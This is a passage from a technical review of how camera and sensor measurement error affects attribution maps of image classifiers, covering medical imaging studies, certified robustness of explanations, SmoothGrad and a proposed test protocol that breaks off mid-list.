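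The researchers combined 485 photographs from a public collection, RIM-ONE DL, with 254 from their own hospital. They trained 20 networks, five for each of four convolutional designs, and kept 148 photographs for testing. They also tested the networks on three outside collections: REFUGE (1,200 photographs), DRISHTI-GS1 (101) and G1020 (1,020).

The researchers divided each photograph into six sectors of the optic disc and the surrounding background. For each map, they kept the pixels whose values exceeded 75% of the maximum and found which sector contained the most of them. A sector's relevance is the share of maps in which it contained the most. They started with nine attribution methods and dropped two whose maps changed too little when they retrained the networks with half of the labels randomised.

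The table gives the relevance of five sectors, averaged over the methods and designs, in photographs that the networks classified as glaucoma. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and the accuracy on healthy eyes, and is given for the best network of each design.

| | Own test set | REFUGE | DRISHTI-GS1 | G1020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 93–97% | 85–89% | 79–85% | 50–53% |
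| Temporal | 23% | 22% | 26% | 25% |
| Lower temporal | 17% | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| Upper temporal | 10% | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| Nasal | 16% | 18% | 22% | 17% |
| Background | 17% | 24% | 15% | 28% |

On Sigut and colleagues' own photographs, the temporal and lower temporal sectors ranked first and second, which roughly matches medical criteria. On the outside collections, the nasal sector or the background ranked in the top two. They conclude that the agreement with medical standards disappears on images from other sources, even when accuracy falls only slightly.

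The results support a weaker conclusion. The three temporal sectors together ranked first in 51% of maps on the researchers' own photographs, 50% on DRISHTI-GS1 and 43% on each of the other two collections. The ranking changed, but the shares changed little. On DRISHTI-GS1, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points while the temporal share stayed almost the same.

Wrong predictions may explain part of the shift. Each map explains the class the network predicted, even when the prediction is wrong. Only 10% of the eyes in REFUGE have glaucoma, so even a fairly accurate network produces many false alarms. Based on the published accuracy figures, about half of the REFUGE eyes that the four best networks classified as glaucoma were healthy, and a healthy eye has no damaged rim for a map to highlight. On G1020, the networks did no better than chance, so there is little reason to expect their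 maps to make medical sense.

Patients, diagnostic labels and selection rules also differed between the collections. The hospital excluded patients with other eye diseases, for example, while G1020 contains images from routine practice without strict entry criteria. The study therefore measures the effect of changing the image source, not the camera alone. Photographing the same eyes with two cameras would isolate the camera's effect.

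The training set contains a possible shortcut. Glaucoma is present in 75% of the hospital photographs, which all came from one camera model, but in only 35% of the RIM-ONE DL photographs. A network that recognised only the source could be correct about 68% of the time. The networks did much better, but they may still have used the source as one clue. Sigut and colleagues offer other explanations for the importance of the background, including nerve fibres outside the disc and the networks' sensitivity to texture.

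### Simulated errors in a software toolkit

Simulation avoids the problem of changing patients by applying different errors to the same image. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is a software package that applies these errors in controlled steps. Its user demonstration, *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, combines NRTK with a second package that computes attribution maps. The demonstration describes the link between these maps and natural robustness (how well a network performs under natural corruption) as "currently unclear".

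The demonstration uses a vision transformer and two CIFAR-10 pictures, a cat and a ship. The software makes an occlusion map for the correct class by covering each 2 × 2 patch of pixels with grey in turn. It then repeats this after replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 block.

| Size of block | Cat: correlation with the clean map | Ship: correlation with the clean map |
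|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | −0.09 | 0.50 |
| 5 × 5 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| 7 × 7 | −0.07 | 0.05 |

The cat's map no longer resembled the original at the weakest blur, while the ship's changed gradually. The developers write that similarity falls as blur increases, but their other measure, a scaled squared difference, was lower for the 5 × 5 block than for the 3 × 3 block in both pictures. Two pictures of 32 × 32 pixels cannot establish a trend. This demonstration uses only plain averaging, although NRTK can also work with pyBSM, a package that models an imaging system's optics and detector.

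A longer guide from NRTK sets out a more complete test on satellite pictures. The test applies five levels of blur and five levels of salt noise, which turns random pixels white, and measures accuracy at each level. It then uses RISE, which hides random parts of a picture many times and finds which visible parts are associated with a high score. It uses the same random masks for every version of a picture.

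The guide computes one map for the correct class and another for the predicted class, so a user can see whether the evidence for the correct class has weakened or the evidence for another class has strengthened. In its example, salt noise moves the marked area from the edges of a picture to the centre as the prediction changes from "industrial" to "residential". The published run stopped at a software error before it produced any measurements, so this description has no data to support it.

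## How sensor error compares with adversarial perturbation

Much of the evidence that attribution maps are unstable comes from adversarial attacks rather than camera error. In the best-known experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues also tested random changes, which are closer to sensor noise, for comparison. Neither kind of change directly shows how camera error affects an attribution map.

### Random and optimised changes

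Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and used the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to explain the predictions of SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They then changed the photographs, either randomly or by attack, without moving any pixel value by more than a limit ε. The random changes moved each pixel value up or down by exactly ε. For the attacks, an optimiser took 300 small steps to find a change that altered the explanation map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label.

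With ε = 8 grey levels out of 255, the maps before and after a random change shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels for all three attribution methods. The random changes therefore replaced most of the top pixels, but the overlap was still far higher than the 2% or so expected from two unrelated maps of 224 × 224 pixels. The attacks reduced the overlap much further and barely affected the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

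The random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Small patches gained or lost importance, but the centre of mass moved little. An overlap below 30% may therefore overstate the damage for a clinician looking for a region. The attacks, however, could move the whole map. In one photograph of a trailer truck, an attack shifted the importance to a cloud above the truck.

The attacks were stronger because of the direction of their changes, not the size. A random change moves every value by the full ε, so its L2 length is the greatest that the limit allows, about 12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the earlier example with 100 sensitive directions, the worst error changed the gradient map about 39 times as much as white noise of the same length.

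A random change of 8 grey levels is also larger than the noise of a phone camera in good light. With the shot noise and read noise of the Pixel 4a and a tone curve with a power of 1/2.2, the noise before any denoising is 1.5 grey levels in a full pixel and 2 in a pixel that is 1% full. In dim light, if the camera amplifies the signal 16 times, the noise in the brightest pixels rises to about 6 levels. The noise in the experiment is therefore closer to that of a poor low-light photograph than that of an ordinary one.

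*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that the attacks by Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues can change a map by an arbitrarily large amount. It gives no proof of its own, and the claim is too strong for any given ReLU network. Such a network has finitely many linear regions and therefore finitely many gradients, which limits how much its gradient map can change.

### Arguments for and against testing sensor error separately

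Sensor error occurs in every image, whereas an adversarial perturbation requires an attacker with a motive and access to the image. A hospital that trusts its staff and network might reasonably ignore attacks, but its images will still contain shot noise.

Sensor error can also recur across all the images a device takes, whereas an attack is specific to one image. A wrong black level may shift many patients' explanation maps in similar ways, and doctors who compare these maps could mistake the shared shift for a medical finding.

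Researchers who study adversarial attacks usually keep the changes too small to see. Repetto and colleagues allowed changes of up to two grey levels in their main test. Many sensor errors are larger. An offset of 3 raw levels can grow to more than 7 in the dark parts of a finished photograph, and a slightly blurred edge can be wrong by 25. An explanation map that stays the same under every attack of two grey levels may still change under errors like these.

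Adversarial attacks are also a poor way to compare attribution methods. In Repetto and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ was robust to simulated corruption but much less robust to attack. A laboratory that chose a method for its resistance to attack might therefore reject one that works well with its camera.

The main argument against separate tests is that a sensor error is one of the possible changes to an image. If no change below a certain size can alter the map, then no sensor error below that size can alter it. The laboratory wouldn't need to know whether the error was random or systematic, or what pattern it had. The guarantee would also apply to the most important comparison, between the recorded image and the unknown error-free one, as long as they differ by less than that size.

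A failed attack does not provide such a guarantee, because a better optimiser might have succeeded. It takes a mathematical proof, called a certificate.

### How certificates work

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certify the robustness of a smoothed version of the gradient map. They add strong random noise to many copies of the image, compute a map for each copy and mark its most important pixels. Each pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it was marked.

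These shares cannot change quickly. If the image changes slightly, most of the noisy copies that it could produce were already likely before the change. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the shares of two pixels, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the added noise and $\rho$ the L2 length of the change to the image. Pixel $i$ is certain to stay ahead of pixel $j$ if

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_i) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j) \ge \frac{2\rho}{\sigma},$$

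where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the corresponding point on the normal distribution. For shares of 90% and 40%, the left side is 1.53. With $\sigma = 0.2$, or 51 grey levels, the order is safe for any change up to a length of 0.15.

The same comparison guarantees a minimum top-k overlap. Suppose k is 1,000 and the pixel ranked 600th is safely ahead of the one ranked 1,400th. Then at least 600 of the top 1,000 pixels must stay. If fewer stayed, at least 401 pixels would leave the top 1,000 and the same number would enter. At least one of those leaving would be from the first 600, and at least one of those entering would be from below rank 1,400. The second would have to overtake the first, which the margin between ranks 600 and 1,400 rules out.

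In their main test on ImageNet, Levine and colleagues certified changes up to a length of 0.03, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and counted the top 20% of the map as important. The usual SmoothGrad, which averages gradients instead of marks, gave no useful guarantee. They used 8,192 noisy copies because with only 50, the margin for sampling error is so wide that one pixel would have to lead another by at least 79 percentage points.

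Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They add noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ to 100 copies of an image and check whether a pixel ranks in the top K% of each map. If it falls on the same side of that line with a probability above $\tau = 0.75$, it will stay there for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10 .$$

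The resulting map marks each pixel as certainly important, certainly unimportant or undecided. A clinician could see which parts of the map to rely on, which a single overlap figure does not show.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. At full resolution, almost no pixels qualified for the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The masking method RISE did best, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. More pixels qualified when the researchers computed maps at the network's last layer, where the grid is coarser. However, the plain gradient's pixels qualified there only because the method produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, which made its maps stable but uninformative. The researchers also certified maps against perturbations of length 0.17 and 0.22, at which most methods left more pixels undecided.

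Both certificates apply to the smoothed map. A laboratory that displays an ordinary gradient map gets no guarantee from them.

In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) bound the values of a class activation map without using random noise. A class activation map is a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the last feature maps with the network's own final-layer weights. The method follows the largest allowed input change through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value each cell of the map could take. The set of top cells cannot change if the lowest possible value of every cell in it exceeds the highest possible value of every cell outside it. The algorithm then searches for the largest input change that passes this test.

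For one picture of a "no entry" sign, the largest certified change was 0.0009 in every pixel value, or 0.23 grey levels. The guarantee covered the top 15 of 576 cells. An attack on the same picture with a limit of 0.002 replaced only one of those 15 cells, which few users would notice. On 200 pictures of two kinds of sign, attacks typically succeeded at about five times the certified size, so the true limit lies between the two. The pictures measured 48 × 48 pixels and the network had four convolutional layers. Gu and colleagues state that the method does not yet scale to the networks in real vehicles.

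### A doubtful guarantee

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) claims much larger certified sizes. The method ranks the pixels for each of several noisy copies of the image, gives each pixel points according to its rank, and adds up the points to produce the final map. The proof uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to bound how much a change in the image can alter the map.

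The table gives the figures for VGG-16 on photographs of everyday objects. The attack was designed against the plain gradient map, so one designed against the smoothed map might do more damage to it.

| Largest change in any pixel value | Guaranteed overlap | Overlap measured under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (5 grey levels) | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| 0.03 (8 grey levels) | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.04 (10 grey levels) | 27.1% | 62.8% |

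The guaranteed figures should not be relied on, because the proof seems to have a gap. It calculates the divergence for a single pixel value and uses the result for the whole image, but with independent noise, the whole image's divergence is the sum of the divergences of all its pixel values.

The gap matters for large images. Suppose all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image shift by 0.03, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in these experiments. The shift then has a length of 11.6, or 116 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The distributions of noisy copies of the two images are almost entirely separate, so a proof based only on their similarity cannot guarantee anything about the maps. The measured overlaps are still useful evidence.

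### The length of ordinary noise

To find out whether a certificate covers a camera's noise, one can calculate the noise's length. If each of $d$ pixel values has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the typical length is $s\sqrt d$. For noise of 2 grey levels on a 224 × 224 colour image,

$$\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.0 .$$

This length hardly varies between exposures because many independent errors contribute to it. Its standard deviation is only about 0.006, so there is no realistic chance that an exposure's error will fall within a radius of 0.22.

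| Certificate | Measure of size | Certified size | Size of noise of 2 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | L2 length | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| Anani and colleagues | L2 length | 0.10 to 0.22 | 3.0 |
| Gu and colleagues | Largest change in any value | 0.0009 | 0.03 |

The comparison assumes that Anani and colleagues also use a 0-to-1 scale for pixel values. If they first divided the values by the standard deviation of the training images, as is common, their radii would be even smaller on that scale.

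Ordinary noise is therefore about 14 times as long as the largest radius in Anani and colleagues' tests and 100 times as long as the one in Levine and colleagues' main test. Even rounding each value to a whole grey level causes an error of length about 0.44, twice the largest certified radius. More smoothing would not close the gap, because reaching a radius of 3.0 with $\tau = 0.75$ would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.5, several times the whole range from black to white, which would leave nothing of the image.

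The certificates cover some sensor faults. If a single pixel is 30 grey levels too bright in all three colours, the error has a length of 0.20, just inside the largest radius. The certificates also cover a few slightly warm pixels if their combined error is within that radius.

Shrinking a large photograph also reduces random noise. If software reduces the shorter side from 3,000 pixels to 224 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 180 old ones. Independent noise falls from 2 grey levels to 0.15, and its length falls to 0.23, just above the largest certified radius. But medical networks often work on small images or on patches cut out at full resolution, with little or no averaging. Averaging also does not reduce a constant offset. An offset of one grey level remains one grey level in every value of the smaller image and has a length of 1.5, far above every certified radius.

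A guarantee against every change does, in principle, make separate tests unnecessary, but present certificates are too small for this to apply to most cameras. Ordinary noise does not necessarily ruin the maps, though. Levine and colleagues found their guarantee loose when they compared it with the effect of large attacks, and random noise does less harm than an attack.

### Guarantees for a known kind of noise

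A certificate against adversarial perturbation must cover the worst direction, which random sensor noise almost never takes. A guarantee that only has to hold for most exposures need not cover that direction, which makes an enormous difference for the smoothed maps.

The proof by Levine and colleagues implies that a change of length $\rho$ moves $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$ by at most $\rho/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and a length of 3.0, that limit is 20, which allows a share to go from almost 100% to almost zero. For independent, normally distributed sensor noise with standard deviation $s$, a standard result in probability theory (the Gaussian Poincaré inequality) limits the standard deviation of $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$ between exposures to

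$$\frac{s}{\sigma} = \frac{2/255}{0.15} \approx 0.05 .$$

If a pixel is marked in about 90% of the noisy copies, that share would vary by only about one percentage point between exposures. Estimating the share from 100 copies adds a sampling error of three points, so the method's random sampling would affect the estimate more than sensor noise would.

This calculation works only for smoothed maps. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use sampling, which needs no smoothing, but they study a different kind of change. Their explanations are sets of image patches, and they test whether the network's label stays the same when they reveal a few more patches. In one example, revealing three extra patches changes the label from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef". Under what they call hard stability, one such change is enough to reject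 the explanation, whereas soft stability measures how often the label stays the same.

Their statistical argument applies to any test with a yes-or-no result, so a laboratory could use it for sensor noise. It might require a map to share at least 80% of its top 1,000 pixels with a reference map, and then test independent noisy versions of the image. If all $N$ versions pass, the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, provided that

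$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

If none of 59 versions of an image fails, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 5%. If some fail, measuring the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with the same confidence requires 738 versions. Neither figure depends on the number of pixels in the image, although the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the pixel count.

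The guarantee holds only for the noise that the laboratory sampled. If the laboratory simulates independent noise but the camera's software produces correlated noise, the guarantee does not apply to that camera. It also does not cover attacks, or faults that develop later.

Systematic error is a harder problem because repeated exposures do not reveal a constant offset. A laboratory that photographed the same object 59 times instead of simulating the exposures would still miss it. Simulated exposures do not reveal it either if the simulation leaves it out.

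If the laboratory knows the offset, it can add that value to every simulated exposure and compare the resulting maps with the map of the corrected image. If it knows only that the offset lies between 0 and 3 grey levels, it can try several values in that range, but it must use the same value for all the pixels and exposures of each simulated camera. Drawing a new value for each pixel would turn most of the systematic error into random noise.

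Passing the test for 90% of the possible offsets does not mean that 90% of a hospital's scans are safe, because the hospital has one scanner with one offset. The map of a given scan may therefore pass at almost every exposure or fail at almost every one.

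## Reducing and reporting the effect of measurement error

A hospital that measures its scanner's offset can subtract it from each image before the image reaches the network. This calibration reduces systematic error but not random error, whereas averaging repeated exposures reduces only random error. Changes to the network's training or to the attribution method leave both errors in the image and are meant to make the attribution map less sensitive to them.

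### Calibration and repeated exposures

Calibrating only the new images can introduce errors if the network has learned to cancel the offset. The linear network from the earlier example, $S' = x_1 + 2x_2 - 4$, gives the correct score of 5 for the recorded image (3, 3). If the hospital subtracts the camera's offset of 2 from pixel 2, the image becomes (3, 1) and the score falls to 1. The hospital therefore has to correct the training images too and retrain the network.

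Averaging has practical limits. Sixteen CT scans expose the patient to sixteen times the X-ray dose of one scan. If the patient moves between scans, the movement blurs the average, which replaces a random error with a systematic one.

Both steps should bring attribution maps closer to the error-free map, but there seems to be no direct evidence of this. Lyu, Mohammadi and their colleagues measured or corrected sensor errors but did not compute attribution maps, while Repetto, Zhang and their colleagues computed maps using simulated errors.

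The nearest evidence comes from repeated brain scans. In *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used functional MRI, which records brain activity over several minutes. Their neural network predicts a person's scores on two tests of mental ability from the correlations between 200 brain regions. To explain a prediction, they sorted the regions into seven groups, deleted each group's connections in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. Each explanation is therefore a list of seven numbers rather than a pixel map.

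The rank correlation between the lists was 0.95 for two halves of the same scan, but only 0.61 for scans of the same person from different visits. It was still about 0.47 for scans of two different people, so most of the agreement between visits reflects a pattern that everyone shares.

The figure of 0.95 probably overstates the agreement between independent measurements. Each half contained every second image of the series, and the researchers had already filtered out rapid changes, so neighbouring images, taken 0.6 to 6 seconds apart, share some noise as well as signal. The figure of 0.61 probably understates the agreement, because the typical gap between visits was two years, long enough for a patient's brain to change. The researchers also left the repeat visits out of their correction for differences between scanning protocols.

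Agreement between the two halves rose slightly with the length of the scan, as it should if collecting more data, for example through repeated exposures, reduces random error. But sites with longer scans also used different protocols, and the neural network explained less than 10% of the variation in either test score.

### Training with noise or attacks

A laboratory can add noise to the training images so that the network learns to give the same answer with and without it. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, use an approximation that shows why training on altered images affects the map. For a small change $\delta$ to a training image, the loss is

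$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla L(x) + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta ,$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the loss. If $\delta$ is random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every pixel, the middle term averages to zero and the last to $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Training with noise therefore penalises large second derivatives.

Adversarial training replaces the noise with the change that raises the loss most, within a set limit. The middle term then doesn't vanish, so the network also learns to have small gradients. If the attack moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, that term equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Penalising this sum tends to produce maps with a few strong pixels and many near zero.

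Smaller second derivatives reduce the effect of any small input error on the gradient map, whether the error is random or systematic, so either kind of training can in principle help against both.

The evidence for training with noise is mixed. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that it made gradient maps look sharper, but judged this only by eye. Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with very strong noise, about 56% as large as the variation in the image. Accuracy dropped from 84% to 70% on CIFAR-10 but hardly changed on three sets of medical images. Maps from networks trained with noise tend to look more plausible, but Nielsen and colleagues did not find them consistently more faithful.

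Their faithfulness test adds a scaled copy of the map to the image and measures how much accuracy drops. This may disadvantage noise-trained networks, because their training makes them less sensitive to small changes. The researchers partly correct for this by comparing each drop with the drop caused by random noise.

Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate how well maps from adversarially trained networks pointed to the disease, from 0 (no relation) to 5 (clear and unambiguous). Each radiologist saw 100 images of each type. The networks contained batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network using averages from the training data. One version used the same layers for clean and attacked images, and another used separate ones.

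| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, shared layers | Adversarial, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but the best average rating is still between "doubtful" (2) and "definite partial" (3). Networks with separate layers were not significantly less accurate than ordinary ones on the researchers' own test images. On X-rays from another institution, they did slightly worse for three diagnoses.

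One radiologist also compared adversarial training to added noise on 100 chest X-rays. The average rating was 1.14 for noise at 1% of the pixel range, 1.35 for noise at 10%, and 2.14 for adversarial training.

These ratings measure whether a map looks right to an expert. Han and colleagues did not scan anyone twice or add noise to the test images to see whether the maps changed, so the study provides no direct evidence about measurement error.

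### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in March 2026. They compared three versions of a network, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and an added smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map near the start of the network, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The researchers tested the networks on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10, Imagenette and FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), using only images that all three versions classified correctly.

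To measure stability, they added Gaussian noise that left the predicted label unchanged, then calculated the SSIM between the maps with and without the noise. Changed predictions therefore cannot explain the results, although they might in the tests by Repetto and colleagues. The ordinary networks had the least stable maps on all three datasets. Adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing helped further, with the largest gain on Imagenette.

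The table gives their other results for the plain gradient. The Gini index measures sparsity, and is 0 when all pixels are equally important and close to 1 when a few have nearly all the importance. Relative output stability is based on the ratio that Agarwal and colleagues proposed, the change in the map divided by the change in the output scores, so lower values are better. The faithfulness test removes the most important pixels first and measures how far accuracy falls, so higher values are better.

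| Images and training | Accuracy | Gini index | Relative output stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| FMNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| FMNIST, adversarial and smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial and smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
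| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial and smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Sparser maps can get a higher SSIM simply because they have more dark pixels. That could explain some of the gain on CIFAR-10, where the Gini index rose a lot, but not the gain on Imagenette, where the index hardly changed.

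Adversarial training worsened relative output stability, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the output scores, on every collection. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make maps change when the output barely does. But the ratio could also rise without the maps becoming less stable, because adversarial training makes the output scores steadier, so the same change in the map is divided by a smaller change in the scores. Smoothing brought the ratio back down, but never to the level of the ordinary network, and by only 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

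Faithfulness stayed the same or improved for the plain gradient with smoothing. For integrated gradients, it rose on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette but fell on FMNIST, from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.28 with adversarial training and smoothing.

The main objection is the loss of accuracy. The networks lost about 10 percentage points on two collections and up to 30 on Imagenette, a loss few hospitals would accept in exchange for steadier maps. Han and colleagues avoided most of this loss by using separate normalisation layers and a large training set, but they did not measure stability.

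In a user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated the smoothed network's maps highest. When asked how much they agreed that they trusted the classification, they gave the smoothed network 3.14 out of 5 and the ordinary one 2.02, although the smoothed network was about 10 points less accurate.

Bhusal and colleagues added only Gaussian noise, so their results do not show whether the maps also resist an offset, a blur or a change of scanner. Debiased-CAM trains a network to reproduce the clean map from degraded images, which directly addresses systematic errors, but only those simulated in training.

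### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad leaves the network as it is and averages its gradients over noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a pixel's gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical and have the same, correct label. They argue that a local average is therefore more meaningful than the gradient at a single point. The calculation has four steps:

1. Make $n$ copies of the recorded image $y$.
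2. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score for each copy.
4. Average the gradients pixel by pixel.

In symbols,

$$\hat M(y) = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(y + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the final map shows absolute values, taking them after averaging is safer, for the reason given earlier. The same procedure works with other gradient-based methods, such as integrated gradients.

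Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the image's range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They based both figures on how the maps looked, since they had no correct map to compare with. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with noise of 5 to 20% and about 50 copies.

SmoothGrad cannot remove an offset that is already in the image. If the recorded image is $y = x + b + e$, every copy contains the same systematic error $b$ and the same random error $e$. With enough copies, the average approaches

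$$\mathbb E_\eta\big[\nabla S_c(x + b + e + \eta)\big],$$

in which only the added noise $\eta$ averages out. The exposure's own random error remains too, which makes SmoothGrad different from averaging repeated exposures, where $e$ changes each time.

In the earlier example of $S = x_1x_2$, the camera records (0.50, 0.52) as (0.50, 0.48). SmoothGrad gives (0.48, 0.50) however many copies it uses, so pixel 2 still wrongly ranks first.

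However, SmoothGrad can make the map less sensitive to the error. The next table extends the earlier example to stronger added noise. In that example, $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and the sensor reads pixel 1 too low by 0.04.

| Method | Map of the true image (0.52, 0.50) | Map of the recorded image (0.48, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.04 | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.36, 0.64) |
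| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.20 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

With stronger noise, the offset changes the map less, but the ranking is still wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes choosing the noise level as a trade-off between locality, which needs little noise, and stability, which needs more.

A laboratory could instead match the added noise to its sensor, though this proposal still needs testing. The laboratory would add noise to the raw file, with the variance it has measured at each brightness, and then run every copy through the camera's usual processing. The copies would have realistic correlations between pixels, unlike copies with independent noise added to the finished photograph.

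Noise matched to the sensor's would smooth the map much less than the usual settings do. Noise of 10% of the range is about 25 grey levels, whereas a phone camera's noise in good light is 1.5 to 2 grey levels. Copies with sensor-matched noise are therefore more useful for estimating how much the map would vary between exposures than for making it steadier.

A smooth attribution map can also change from one exposure to the next. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that a new weighting of the integration path leaves less noise in the map than external smoothing does. One of the paper's two noise measures applies a 3 × 3 filter to a single map to find abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so a completely uniform map would get a perfect score. Measuring the effect of sensor noise requires comparing maps from different exposures.

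### Passing the instrument's uncertainty on to the map

Some error remains after all these steps, and users should know how much it affects the map. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for models that replace computationally intensive simulations, notes that measurement noise in the data carries through to the explanation. It recommends estimating and reporting the resulting uncertainty to avoid overconfident conclusions.

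Measurement science has standard rules for such calculations, set out in a group of documents called the GUM. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) points out that these documents could apply to any machine-learning model that predicts a quantity but do not address models that predict a class. They could still be used for attribution maps, because a model's score for a class such as "malignant" is a quantity, and so is each value in the map of that score.

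Chiaburu and colleagues compared two ways of calculating how uncertainty in the input affects the map, the covariance formula $J\Sigma J^\top$ and simulation. The formula requires the derivative of every map value with respect to every input value. Their program estimated these derivatives by changing one input value at a time, which takes 2,352 additional maps for a 28 × 28 colour image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 one. The same derivatives can then be used for any noise level. Simulation requires new maps for each noise level, but a hundred may be enough for a rough estimate.

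Simulation is the better choice for most image classifiers because the formula can fail for gradient maps of ReLU networks. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that a large disagreement between the two methods may mean the explanation is unreliable. It may also mean only that the formula is unsuitable for a network whose function has sharp corners, in which case the simulated result can still be correct.

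The laboratory draws one set of systematic errors for each simulated camera, within the limits set by calibration, and a new set of random errors for each exposure. It then computes the map for each simulated exposure and counts how often each pixel ranks among the top 1,000. A display could use one colour for pixels that rank there in at least 95% of the simulations and another for less certain ones, so that a clinician can see which regions stay important. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related display by Chakraborty and colleagues, who computed an average map and a variance map from a group of Bayesian neural networks. Their variance map reflects uncertainty about the network rather than the instrument.

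The simulation should start from the cleanest image available, ideally an average of several exposures. A single recorded image already contains random errors, so adding simulated errors makes it noisier than a real image.

The uncertainty of a calibration limits how certain a map can become. For $S = x_1x_2$, suppose that pixel 2 reads 0.02 brighter than pixel 1 after calibration, so that pixel 1 ranks first in the gradient map. The random error in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.04, and the correction to pixel 2 has a standard uncertainty of 0.01. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and nothing else is known about the scene, the ranking has about a 64% probability of being right. Averaging repeated exposures with the same 0.02 difference would reduce the random error but not the uncertainty of the correction, so the probability could not rise above about 98%.

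| Exposures averaged | Uncertainty of the difference | Probability that pixel 1 ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 64% |
| 16 | 0.017 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.011 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 98% |

Taking more than 100 exposures gains at most two percentage points. To reduce the uncertainty further, the laboratory would need a better calibration.

### A test protocol

A clinic that photographs skin lesions could test its own system with several cameras and about 30 lesions. It would proceed as follows:

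1. **Fix the settings.** Choose the network, attribution method, baseline and similarity measures in advance, and decide whether to explain the score or the probability. Use at least two measures, such as top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation.
2. **Measure the method's own variation.** If the method uses random numbers, as SmoothGrad does, compute the map twice from the same file with new ones each time.
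3. **Repeat the exposure.** Photograph each lesion 32 times without moving the camera, and save the raw files. Compare the maps of single exposures, then the maps of two averages of 16.
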